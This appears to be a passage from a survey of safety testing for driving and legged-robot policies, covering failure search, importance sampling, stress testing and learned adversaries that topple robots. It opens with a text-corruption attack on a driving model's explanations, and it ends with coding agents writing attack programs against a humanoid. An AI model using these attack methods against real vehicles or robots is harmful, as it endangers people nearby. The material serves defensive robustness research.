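To carry out this attack on a road, someone would have to alter the text that reaches the model. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that faulty speech recognition could produce similar corruption, but they altered the text directly and did not test a microphone. A simple program that normalises letters and corrects words against a short list cut the overall attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's explanations from 84% to 43%. The researchers did not test the program against attackers who adapt to it.

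### Why open-loop scores mislead

Training can also improve a planner's open-loop results without making it safer in closed loop. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (October 2026) further trained DiffusionDrive on different sets of 50 dangerous scenes. They generated their own set specifically for DiffusionDrive. In each of its scenes, another car moves to make the planner crash, and the planner learns from a safe escape path.

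They compared it with three alternatives. Recovery scenes start the car off course, with no hostile vehicle. Scripted scenes include one that is either stationary or oncoming. In "Challenger-style" scenes another vehicle passes close by, but the planner learns from that vehicle's recorded path, which does not change in response to the planner.

The open-loop test, Challenger, consists of generated videos of dangerous traffic. NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop test, is a simulator that stages likely collisions.

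| Extra training for DiffusionDrive | Open-loop collisions | Distance from recorded path | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 2.37 m | 37.5% |
| Recovery scenes | 0.86% | 1.53 m | 34.7% |
| Scripted scenes | 0.78% | 1.38 m | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style scenes | 0.63% | 1.22 m | 38.8% |
| Planner-specific scenes | 1.02% | 1.98 m | 19.2% |

Extra training on the Challenger-style scenes gave the best open-loop results but the worst closed-loop result, no better than with no extra training. The planner-specific scenes gave the weakest open-loop results of the four sets but halved the closed-loop collision rate. For another planner, SparseDrive, the Challenger-style scenes lowered both collision rates, from 1.00% to 0.87% in open loop and from 28.0% to 19.1% in closed loop, so the mismatch is not universal.

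The scoring method explains part of the mismatch. Challenger measures each plan's error against a recorded path that passes close to the hostile vehicle without reacting, so a planner that has learned to swerve gets a larger error. Seyam and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive three times on the same scripted scenes, changing only the path it learned from. The version with the lowest open-loop collision rate had the highest closed-loop rate, though the closed-loop differences were small.

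In *RiskStage* (November 2026), Xie, Shi and colleagues found another mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results. They trained three planners on different proportions of ordinary and dangerous scenes. In an open-loop test on dangerous scenes, all three had their lowest collision rates after training on dangerous scenes alone. In closed-loop testing, the planners scored best when 25% or 50% of the training scenes were dangerous. The closed-loop test covered just 10 scenarios, so the best proportion is uncertain.

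The other cause is feedback. Suppose that a fault in each new plan moves the car $d$ metres sideways, and that the planner's response multiplies any existing offset $e_t$ by $a$:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+d$$

Let $d$ be 0.1 metres. If the planner corrects half of the offset each time, $a$ is 0.5 and the car is never more than 0.2 metres off course. If it instead increases the offset by a fifth each time, $a$ is 1.2 and the car is 2.6 metres off course after ten plans. An open-loop test would measure the same 0.1-metre error in both cases.

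This simple model suggests how an attack can shift a car's path in most clips but cause few collisions. It also means DERAIL's rates could be too high or too low for a car that keeps replanning.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated route on which the planner VAD produced a path of zero length. The car braked fully and stayed at its starting point until time ran out. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a planner can do well on open-loop distance measures largely by using the car's current motion. This shortcut works on recordings of a moving car, but when the car is stationary, a planner that relies on it may keep planning no movement.

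Hu and colleagues added the kind of geometric check that the four planners attacked by DERAIL lack. Their program improves VAD's path in several ways and rejects any version that would bring the car's outline too close to the predicted position of another road user. It also limits the car's speed using a forward radar. Over 220 simulated routes, the whole system reduced collisions from 117 to 97 and increased the average share of a route completed from 56% to 72%. On a subset of 36 routes, removing only the geometric check raised collisions from 10 to 17 and barely changed the distance driven.

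These were ordinary planning errors that occurred without an attacker. The check relies on VAD's predictions of where other road users will be, which come from the same camera images as the path. An attacker who alters the images might therefore corrupt both the plan and the check, although the radar would still measure the distance to an obstacle ahead.

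## Searches for rare failures

The planning errors on VAD's simulated routes were common enough to show up in a few hundred runs. A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs, or once in 100 million miles, can pass every ordinary test. Researchers have therefore developed ways to search for such failures. Some look for accidents that could occur by chance, while others put a hostile driver in the tested car's path.

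### The limits of random testing

Suppose that a policy fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The highest $p$ that remains is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

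because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The DeepMind study *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a manufacturer for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the manufacturer needs about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of that. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than 11 years to drive that far.

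A shorter test is weak evidence, because a car that crashes on average once per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of completing 100 million miles without a crash. If one crash happens during the test, the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles. Even a car ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of failing the test by crashing at least once in 300 million miles. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover such distances, but this exposes the public to the risk that the test is supposed to measure.

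Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but finding a rare failure through random testing still takes many trials. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the humanoid's training had taken (fewer than 300,000).

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

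A neural network could learn to recognise dangerous situations if it had enough examples of failure. A fully trained agent fails too rarely to supply them, but earlier versions of it failed often. Uesato and colleagues trained such a network on those earlier failures in two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives around randomly shaped tracks in the racing simulator TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below a set height.

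During training, the researchers recorded the starting condition $x$ of each run, meaning the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose, and whether the run ended in failure. They also recorded how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest runs, in which the agent failed very often. A neural network then learned from the remaining records to estimate the probability of failure from each starting condition:

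$$f(x)=\Pr(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and computes $f$ for each, which takes very little time. It runs the finished agent only from the starting condition with the highest $f$. If the agent doesn't fail, the program draws a new batch and tries again.

The researchers tested five agents on each task. In driving, the search found a failure after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. Random testing would take about 77 hours to find one fall by the humanoid, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

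A simpler method is to rerun the finished agent from the starting conditions that made it fail during training. This also helped with the humanoid, where the median search took 10,000 episodes. However, one of the five humanoid agents had learned to cope with all those poses but still fell from others. The method found no failures on the driving task.

The predictor is useful only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case in which the probability of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is the difficulty of starting condition $x$ and $h$ is the overall weakness of agent $\theta$. An early version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many examples of failure from which to learn $g$. The search needs only $g$, because $h$ does not affect which starting conditions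 rank highest.

The assumption does not hold if the agent picks up a new fault late in training, for instance by learning to exploit an error in the simulator. No earlier version would have failed in that way, so the predictor could steer the tests away from situations where the finished agent is dangerous.

### Importance sampling

A test that concentrates on dangerous situations will find more failures than ordinary use would produce. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $P_0(x)$ be the frequency of a starting condition in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its frequency in the test. Let $c_t$ be 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate over $n$ tests is

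$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_0(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Suppose that 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, that the car crashes in one of every 100 runs on those tracks, and that it never crashes on the others. The true crash rate is then 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 random runs, a tester would see one crash on average and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose that the tester chooses hairpin tracks for half of the 10,000 runs. These tracks appear 50 times as often in the test as in ordinary use, so each crash on them has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The 5,000 hairpin runs produce about 50 crashes, and the estimate is

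$$\hat p=\frac{50\times 0.02}{10{,}000}=0.0001$$

This is the true rate, and chance typically shifts the estimate by only about 14%.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P_0(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is the true failure probability. In practice they use the predictor's estimate of $f$. Their program draws a random starting condition and keeps it for testing with a probability equal to the square root of that estimate. It therefore keeps a condition with a 1% predicted chance of failure one time in 10, and one with a 0.01% chance one time in 100.

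A poor predictor can make a single estimate misleading, even though it does not bias the estimate as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested. Suppose that, in the example, the car also crashes once in 10,000 runs on ordinary tracks, which the predictor treats as harmless. The true crash rate is then 0.000199, almost twice as high. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary runs ends in a crash, in which case the estimate stays at about 0.0001. If one does, its weight of 1.98 makes the estimate too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions of the test, but a manufacturer will usually run it only once.

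In the experiments, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. Measuring how often the humanoid falls took far more episodes than finding one fall, which took 33.

The researchers also used the estimates to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so random testing gave no basis for choosing among them. The version the researchers chose with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the average choice from random testing. The last version was not the most reliable, because the failure rate went up and down during training.

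### The most likely path to a failure

Uesato and colleagues controlled only the starting condition, but many accidents depend on a sequence of events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search over such sequences. At each time step $t$, the search program chooses a disturbance $w_t$, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. Its aim is to find

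$$\max_{w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(w_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $T$ is the length of the run. Without the probabilities, the search would be too easy, because some collision is almost always possible. An oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, for example, and no policy could avoid the crash.

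Suppose that a pedestrian can cause a collision either by leaping into the road, which has a probability of 1 in a million, or by changing pace three times, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The three changes together have a probability of 1 in 125,000, so the search should rank them above the leap.

Reinforcement learning can carry out the search if the reward has three parts. At each step, the search program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a bonus if the run ended in failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely failure path has the highest total reward. The distance penalty helps the program tell a near miss from a safe run before it has found any failure.

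The program doesn't need access to the tested system's internal workings. In one version, it controls only the seed of the simulator's random number generator and replays a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier situation. Lee and colleagues used this version to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and reported the near collisions they found to its developers. Another version runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them, so engineers can check whether a software update has introduced new weaknesses.

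*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour. The search program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them. It found a collision in all three scenarios. In two, the pedestrian was to blame for walking into the car's path, so engineers had no reason to change the car. In the other, the car was to blame because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb.

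The car followed simple rules that the researchers knew to be unsafe, so the experiment tested the search method more than the car. The ranking of failures also depended on their model, in which pedestrians hold a steady course on average and do not react to the car. A different pedestrian model could make another collision the most likely.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tends to find unavoidable collisions and to keep finding the same kind of failure. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures.

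### Dense reinforcement learning

The crash rate depends on every path that leads to a crash, so it can't be calculated from the most likely path alone. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) estimates the rate by combining hostile traffic with importance sampling.

The researchers trained simulated drivers to make a dangerous manoeuvre when it was likely to reveal a weakness in the tested car. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The researchers therefore made the training data "dense" by removing the uneventful moments and joining the dangerous ones together, so that the network learned only from moments that could affect whether a crash happened. They knew how much more often their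 simulated drivers made each manoeuvre than the human drivers in their traffic data, so they could use importance weights to correct for the extra danger during testing.

The researchers used the method to test a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track. The car's software received simulated vehicles as if they were on the track, so a collision with one did no damage. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The estimated crash rate is unbiased only with respect to their model of human driving. If that model makes a dangerous manoeuvre too rare, the estimate will be too low.

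### Traffic that leaves the tested car at fault

A useful search for faults in a driving policy must avoid collisions that no driver could have prevented. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, did this by choosing a situation in which the tested car would normally be to blame for a collision. The tested car follows an adversary car along a straight highway and should stay two seconds behind it. The adversary can only accelerate, at up to 2 m/s², and brake, at up to 6 m/s². It cannot tamper with the tested car's sensor data. Its reward increases as the time gap between the cars shrinks.

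The researchers tested one policy trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning. Both had earlier completed 10 hours of simulated driving without a collision, behind a car with scripted movements. The imitation policy had looked safer because its smallest gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the other. Under attack, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning policy 16 times, in 50,000 episodes each of up to five minutes.

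The crashes revealed a fault in the imitation policy. When the gap was longer than two seconds, the policy accelerated to close it, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to slow down, speed up again, wait until the tested car was accelerating hard towards it, and then brake as hard as allowed. A human driver who did this on purpose might well share the blame, but the fault could also matter in ordinary stop-and-go traffic.

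The comparison with the earlier tests overstates the search's advantage. At the policies' training speeds, the adversary needed an average of 563 episodes, or about 47 hours of driving, to cause the imitation policy's first collision. That is nearly five times as long as the scripted test. A scripted test of the same length might also have found a collision, though probably not thousands.

Assigning blame is harder when several cars are changing lanes. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to write the reward for the adversaries. For each of three accident types, the model described when the tested car would be responsible and wrote six candidate reward functions in code. In one example, the code checked that the tested car had started a lane change and that the adversaries had not steered or accelerated sharply. A person chose the best candidate using statistics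 and videos of the resulting accidents. The researchers then trained a second reward model to score the intended accidents higher than others.

The tests of AED covered three driving policies, with two or three adversaries. On a simulated highway, AED caused the intended type of accident, with the tested car at fault, in 12% to 100% of runs, depending on the policy and accident type. It beat a method with a hand-written reward in all 18 comparisons. At a roundabout, its success rate was between 0% and 24%, and the hand-written reward did better in 4 of 18 comparisons. A language model wrote the criteria for blame, so a court or an accident investigator might judge some of these collisions differently.

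In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) focused on making the hostile traffic plausible. They took recorded traffic scenes and used a language model trained on types of collision to choose one car as the attacker. Up to two other cars could limit the tested car's room to escape but were not allowed to hit it. A filter checked for paths that left the road, ignored traffic signals, required impossible movements or endangered other vehicles.

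These restrictions barely reduced the number of collisions. Without them, the attack succeeded in 96.2% of scenes, and 58.8% of the results broke the acceleration limit. With them, it succeeded in 92.4% of scenes, and 13% of the results still showed implausible driving that broke the limit.

In these tests, the attacked car followed its recorded path and could not brake or swerve. Against three controllers that could react, the success rate was 39% to 47% on the first attempt. It rose to 52% to 55% when the program could adjust its attack up to five times in response to the controller's escapes. KG-ASG identifies which hostile car caused the collision, but does not establish that the attacked car was at fault. The supporting cars can block the attacked car's escape routes, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

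### Forecasting a robot's failures from edited images

All these searches need a simulator or a test track. A realistic simulator for a robot that relies on cameras can take months to build, and testing the robot itself in every kind of lighting is slow. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to forecast failures by editing photographs instead.

Researchers studied two policies that control a robot arm as it picks up objects. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions. They chose twelve changes to the surroundings, including coloured lighting, a different table colour, a nearby person and a higher or lower table. For each change, an image generator edited 100 photographs from the robot's cameras, and a second AI model rejected edits that did not match the instructions.

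The researchers then measured how unfamiliar each edited image was to the policy. The policy's neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers before choosing an action. The researchers compared this list with the lists for the most similar training images. They set a threshold so that about 35% of normal images counted as unfamiliar, matching the normal failure rate. The forecast success rate for each change was the share of edited images below the threshold. For example, if 80 of the 100 images with blue lighting were above it, the forecast success rate would be 20%.

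The researchers compared the forecasts with more than 500 trials on the real robot, at least 20 for each policy under each change. The average difference between the forecast and measured success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The forecasts also ranked the changes roughly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. For one policy, the forecasts were right that a change in table height would do much more harm than a person standing nearby. In the trials, the change in height reduced this policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

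With 20 trials, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The 10-point error is therefore close to the best result the experiment could have shown. The 19-point error suggests that the forecasts for that policy were often wrong, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within the noise of a 20-trial measurement.

The forecasts were still useful for choosing which extra training data to collect. The researchers recorded about an hour of demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts: blue lighting, a blue table and a changed table height. Further training on these data raised the success rate in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. It also at least doubled the success rate under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data.

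The method detects only changes visible in an image, so it would miss an object that looks the same but is heavier. The edits are also imperfect. Changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows unchanged, and the two camera views of an added object do not always agree. The method examines only the first image of each attempt, so it cannot forecast a failure that develops as the arm moves.

### What a search can prove

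A random test that finds no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a directed search that finds none usually does not, because its tests do not represent ordinary use. Lee and colleagues point out that such searches generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. Formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model of a system, but it is difficult to apply to large systems.

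A search can easily miss a failure. Kuutti and colleagues trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes each, with speeds limited to between 17 and 30 metres per second, and none caused the reinforcement learning policy to crash. When the researchers raised the upper limit to 35 metres per second, the first crash came after 2,451 episodes on average. If they had stopped 100 episodes earlier, they might have concluded that the policy was safe at those speeds too.

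When a search finds a failure, it shows that the failure is possible in that simulator, but often not how likely it is. KG-ASG's 92.6% success rate against recorded driving is the share of scenes in which the program created a collision. Converting that figure into crashes per mile would require knowing how often real drivers behave like the program's hostile cars. Similarly, the forecasts for the robot arm give the chance of success once the table height has changed, but not the chance that somebody will change it.

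Adaptive stress testing can show that one path to a crash is more likely than another under the chosen model of traffic, but it does not add up the probabilities of all the paths. Koren and colleagues scored each disturbance by its distance from average behaviour rather than calculating exact probabilities. Of the methods described here, only those that use importance sampling estimate an overall failure rate, and that estimate depends on how accurately the tester has described ordinary conditions.

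Even an accurate failure rate applies only to accidents that happen by chance. The pattern of slowing, accelerating and braking that defeated the imitation policy may be extremely rare in normal traffic, but a hostile driver who knows about it could repeat it at will.

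## Attacks on a walking robot

A weakness found in simulation may exist only in the simulator. In 2024, Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich checked this for walking robots. They trained attackers against two ANYmal policies in simulation, then tried an attack on a real robot by giving it false orientation readings. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, even though the readings were off by about as much as its ordinary errors.

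### Two policies and three channels

The simple policy is a small open-source network that is blind to the terrain and has no internal memory. The competition policy, which team CERBERUS used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, has internal memory and controls the legs by adjusting a rhythm generator that keeps them stepping. Its designers trained it for places such as caves and snowy mountains, and it rarely fails in the field.

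Shi and colleagues let the attacker change three things about the competition policy's situation, within limits they based on experience with robots outdoors:

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commands | Turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Orientation readings | Roll, pitch and yaw, the three angles of the body | ±3° |
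| Pushes | Force on the feet | ±15 N |

A force of 15 newtons is about the weight of 1.5 kilograms. The attacker acts every 0.02 seconds, as often as the policy does, and can change each value by at most a tenth of its limit per step. A false tilt therefore takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit of 3°. Against the simple policy, the attacker mostly pushed the body, with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons sideways.

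### The attacker's reward

The attacker is a second neural network that receives the same data as the walking policy and outputs the next disturbance. Reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 at every step until the robot fails, which ends the run. Before discounting, an attacker loses 70 points if it topples the robot after 70 steps and 500 points if it takes 500 steps.

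A fall is rare at the start of training, so this penalty alone gives the attacker little guidance. The auxiliary reward provides hints along the way:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}}=c_1\,g_z+c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_3\sum_j\max\left(0,\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\right)$$

$g_z$ is −1 when the body is level and rises as it tips over. The second term rewards rocking, measured by the body's rotation speeds $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$. The third rewards any joint torque $\tau_j$ above that joint's limit. With all the terms, training settled after 240 rounds and the robot fell. Training took 650 rounds without the rewards for tilting and rocking, and 720 without the torque reward, but the attacker still succeeded. Without the penalty for survival, the attacker never made the robot fall.

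The last part of the attacker's objective is the smoothness penalty. Each factor $\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$ limits how much layer $i$ of the attacking network can amplify a change in its input. The product therefore limits how sharply the attack can change when the robot's state changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the attacker learned to switch between the extreme values. Real orientation errors seldom change sign so fast, so such an attack would reveal little about ordinary use.

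Shi and colleagues also found other kinds of failure by changing the weights of the reward terms. One attacker made the body hit a front leg, and another pushed a knee motor past its torque limit.

### Why reversing the robot's reward failed

The learned attackers that defeated the simulated ant and half-cheetah were given the victim's reward with its sign reversed. When Shi and colleagues tried this on ANYmal, the robot walked badly but did not fall. ANYmal's training reward includes many penalties, such as those for high torques or for missing the commanded speed. Very clumsy walking therefore earns a negative reward, while a fallen robot gets zero, so the attacker gains more from clumsy walking than from a fall.

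If stumbling earns the robot −0.5 points per step, an attacker with the reversed reward gains 250 points by keeping it stumbling for 500 steps, but only 35 by toppling it after 70. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep the robot upright.

The sign reversal can work with a simpler reward. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked simulated ANYmal and Aliengo robots rewarded mainly for speed. An undisturbed Aliengo received about 0.94 points per step, so an attacker with the reversed reward benefits when the robot falls and stops receiving points. Their white-box attack on the observations did more damage than older gradient attacks.

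However, these policies seem to have been unstable even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues define the fall rate as falls divided by control steps and give 0.46% for an unattacked Aliengo. By that definition, the robot fell about once every 215 steps, or roughly every two seconds. Its falls under attack are therefore much weaker evidence that the attack works than falls by a normally stable robot would be.

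### Pushes that standard tests miss

To see whether ordinary tests would have found the weakness, Shi and colleagues had the simple policy walk forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground in simulation. They ran four common push tests, all within the attacker's force limits:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
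- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the random pushes caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. By the 3/n rule, the 1,000 trials give an upper limit on how often random pushes topple the robot, but not on how often pushes chosen by an attacker do.

One of the tests used the maximum force throughout, so greater force does not explain the attacker's success. The attacker could choose the direction of the force to suit the robot's posture. It could also change the force at every control step instead of every two seconds, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of faster changes.

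Human attackers did only slightly better than the push tests. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes to push the robot's body and override its sideways and turning commands.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an attacker that could not observe the joints and could change its disturbance only five times a second. It toppled the robot after 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds for the three volunteers. It also caused more violent falls. The attacker had trained extensively and the volunteers had not practised as much, so the result mainly shows that informal testing by experts is a poor way to find such weaknesses.

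Researchers still test walking robots with fixed pushes. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, measures robustness by suddenly changing the robot's speed in one of four directions and checking whether it falls. This test shows how hard a push the robot can withstand, but it does not search for a sequence of weak pushes that together make the robot fall.

### Toppling the competition policy

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce precise pushes on a real robot, so their hardware attack used only commands and false orientation readings. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the simulated robot and destabilised the real one, and the joints of both moved similarly. They stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the attack failed on both robots.

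They also used motion-capture cameras to measure the robot's own errors as it walked on a flat indoor floor. The errors peaked at almost 3°, and earlier work suggests that they grow on rough or slippery ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in ordinary use is "non-negligible". Their measurements only partly support this. Ordinary errors can be large enough, but they would cause this fall only if they also followed a harmful pattern while the commands changed in a matching way. The researchers did not estimate how often that happens by chance, and the policy's good record in the field suggests that it is rare.

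In simulation, they trained a separate attacker for every combination of the three channels. No attacker limited to one channel toppled the competition policy, but every attacker that used two or three did. This may be because a false tilt makes the robot correct a lean that isn't there, which is dangerous only if a turn or push has already shifted its weight. A better search might still find a successful single-channel attack within these limits.

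The attacker also learned to use the surroundings. On simulated stairs, it first turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall. On flat ground it skipped the turn and attacked at once.

Controllers that do not use a neural network can have the same weakness. A learned attacker with the same reward and limits on commands and orientation errors toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. The A1 used model predictive control, which Skogestad described as repackaged LQG.

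### Domain randomisation under attack

The simple policy had no training against random pushes, so Shi and colleagues used domain randomisation to train a similar policy that also received terrain data. During training, random forces of up to 100 newtons acted on the robot and changed five times a second. A learned attacker with the same maximum force still made the robot fall.

Random forces seldom form a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed in a specific one of eight directions at each of ten successive moments. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts, so it would probably never occur in training. An attacker that learns is rewarded for each push that increases the robot's tilt, so it can build the sequence one step at a time.

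Domain randomisation still helped. To measure how much, the researchers trained attackers that were given the current force limit, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. The policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them. Further training against a learned attacker made it even more robust.

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on a simulated Unitree G1. The attacker could alter the robot's sensor readings, its perception of the ground and its motor commands, all within the limits used for random disturbances. It received a small penalty for every step in which it attacked, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments. In one run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground and attacked when the robot was about to climb stairs.

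The table gives the share of simulated runs that the robot completed:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A test with random disturbances would have shown little difference between the second and third policies. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker more channels than Shi and colleagues did, including the motor torques, so the attack would be even harder for an outsider to carry out.

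The researchers tested each policy on the real robot without attacking it, 20 times on each of five kinds of ordinary terrain. The policy trained with domain randomisation crossed successfully in 64 of 100 trials, and the one trained against the attacker in 90. The success rate rose most on stairs, from 45% to 85%, and on slopes, from 55% to 90%. The attacker had evidently exposed weaknesses that also affect the robot when it is not under attack.

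### Repair and renewed attack

Shi and colleagues repaired the competition policy by training it further in simulation. The robot faced the learned attacker, which now used all three channels, in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. They kept the attacker's share low to avoid making the robot over-cautious. *LiRA* (2024) addresses the same problem in another real four-legged robot by controlling the strength of the disturbances instead.

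The researchers then trained new attackers against the repaired policy. None toppled the robot, in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5° and an operator also pushing it. The repaired policy also worked better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. The repair hardly affected ordinary performance. On four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second, and on rough terrain it fell slightly.

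Weaknesses may remain even though these attacks failed, as a simpler experiment by the same group shows. The group first let an attacker push a robot running the simple policy sideways, in one direction only. The robot fell, and they trained it further against those pushes. They then trained a new attacker that could push in both directions, and it toppled the retrained robot mainly with pushes from the side that the first attacker could not use.

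In another version, the first attacker could push either way but pushed only to one side. After the repair, a second attacker found a weakness on the other side, and a second repair made the robot more resistant to both. The researchers had deliberately left sideways pushes out of the original training, which made this weakness easy to find. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They also did not tamper with the competition policy's readings of ground height, which an attacker might well be able to exploit.

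### What a real attacker would need

The attacker on the real ANYmal received the robot's internal data and altered its commands and orientation readings 50 times a second. It did not need the policy's parameters, but it had trained against a copy of the policy in simulation. An intruder with that much access could probably command the motors directly.

Such access may sometimes be easy to get. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot's internal messaging system had no authentication, so an attacker on the same network could install code on it.

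An attacker might also disturb the orientation sensor from outside. The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) describes attacks that falsify a motion sensor's readings by playing sound through a loudspeaker at the resonant frequency of the sensor's tiny moving parts. To repeat the ANYmal attack this way, an attacker would have to control the commands and use sound to produce a smooth error of a chosen size and direction while the robot walked. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

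The attacker received data on the phase of the competition policy's gait and may have used them, but Shi and colleagues did not analyse the timing of its attacks within a stride. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) therefore overstates their findings when it says they demonstrated that attackers can exploit vulnerable phases of the gait.

### Tests on humanoids in 2026

Benaharon and colleagues replaced the learned attacker with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. A simulated G1 had to walk 3 metres across a flat floor. In each of eight rounds, the agents wrote five attack programs and one defence program after seeing the previous round's programs and results. The attack programs could send false messages inside the robot's software. The defence could filter incoming data and send its own commands, but the walking policy stayed the same throughout.

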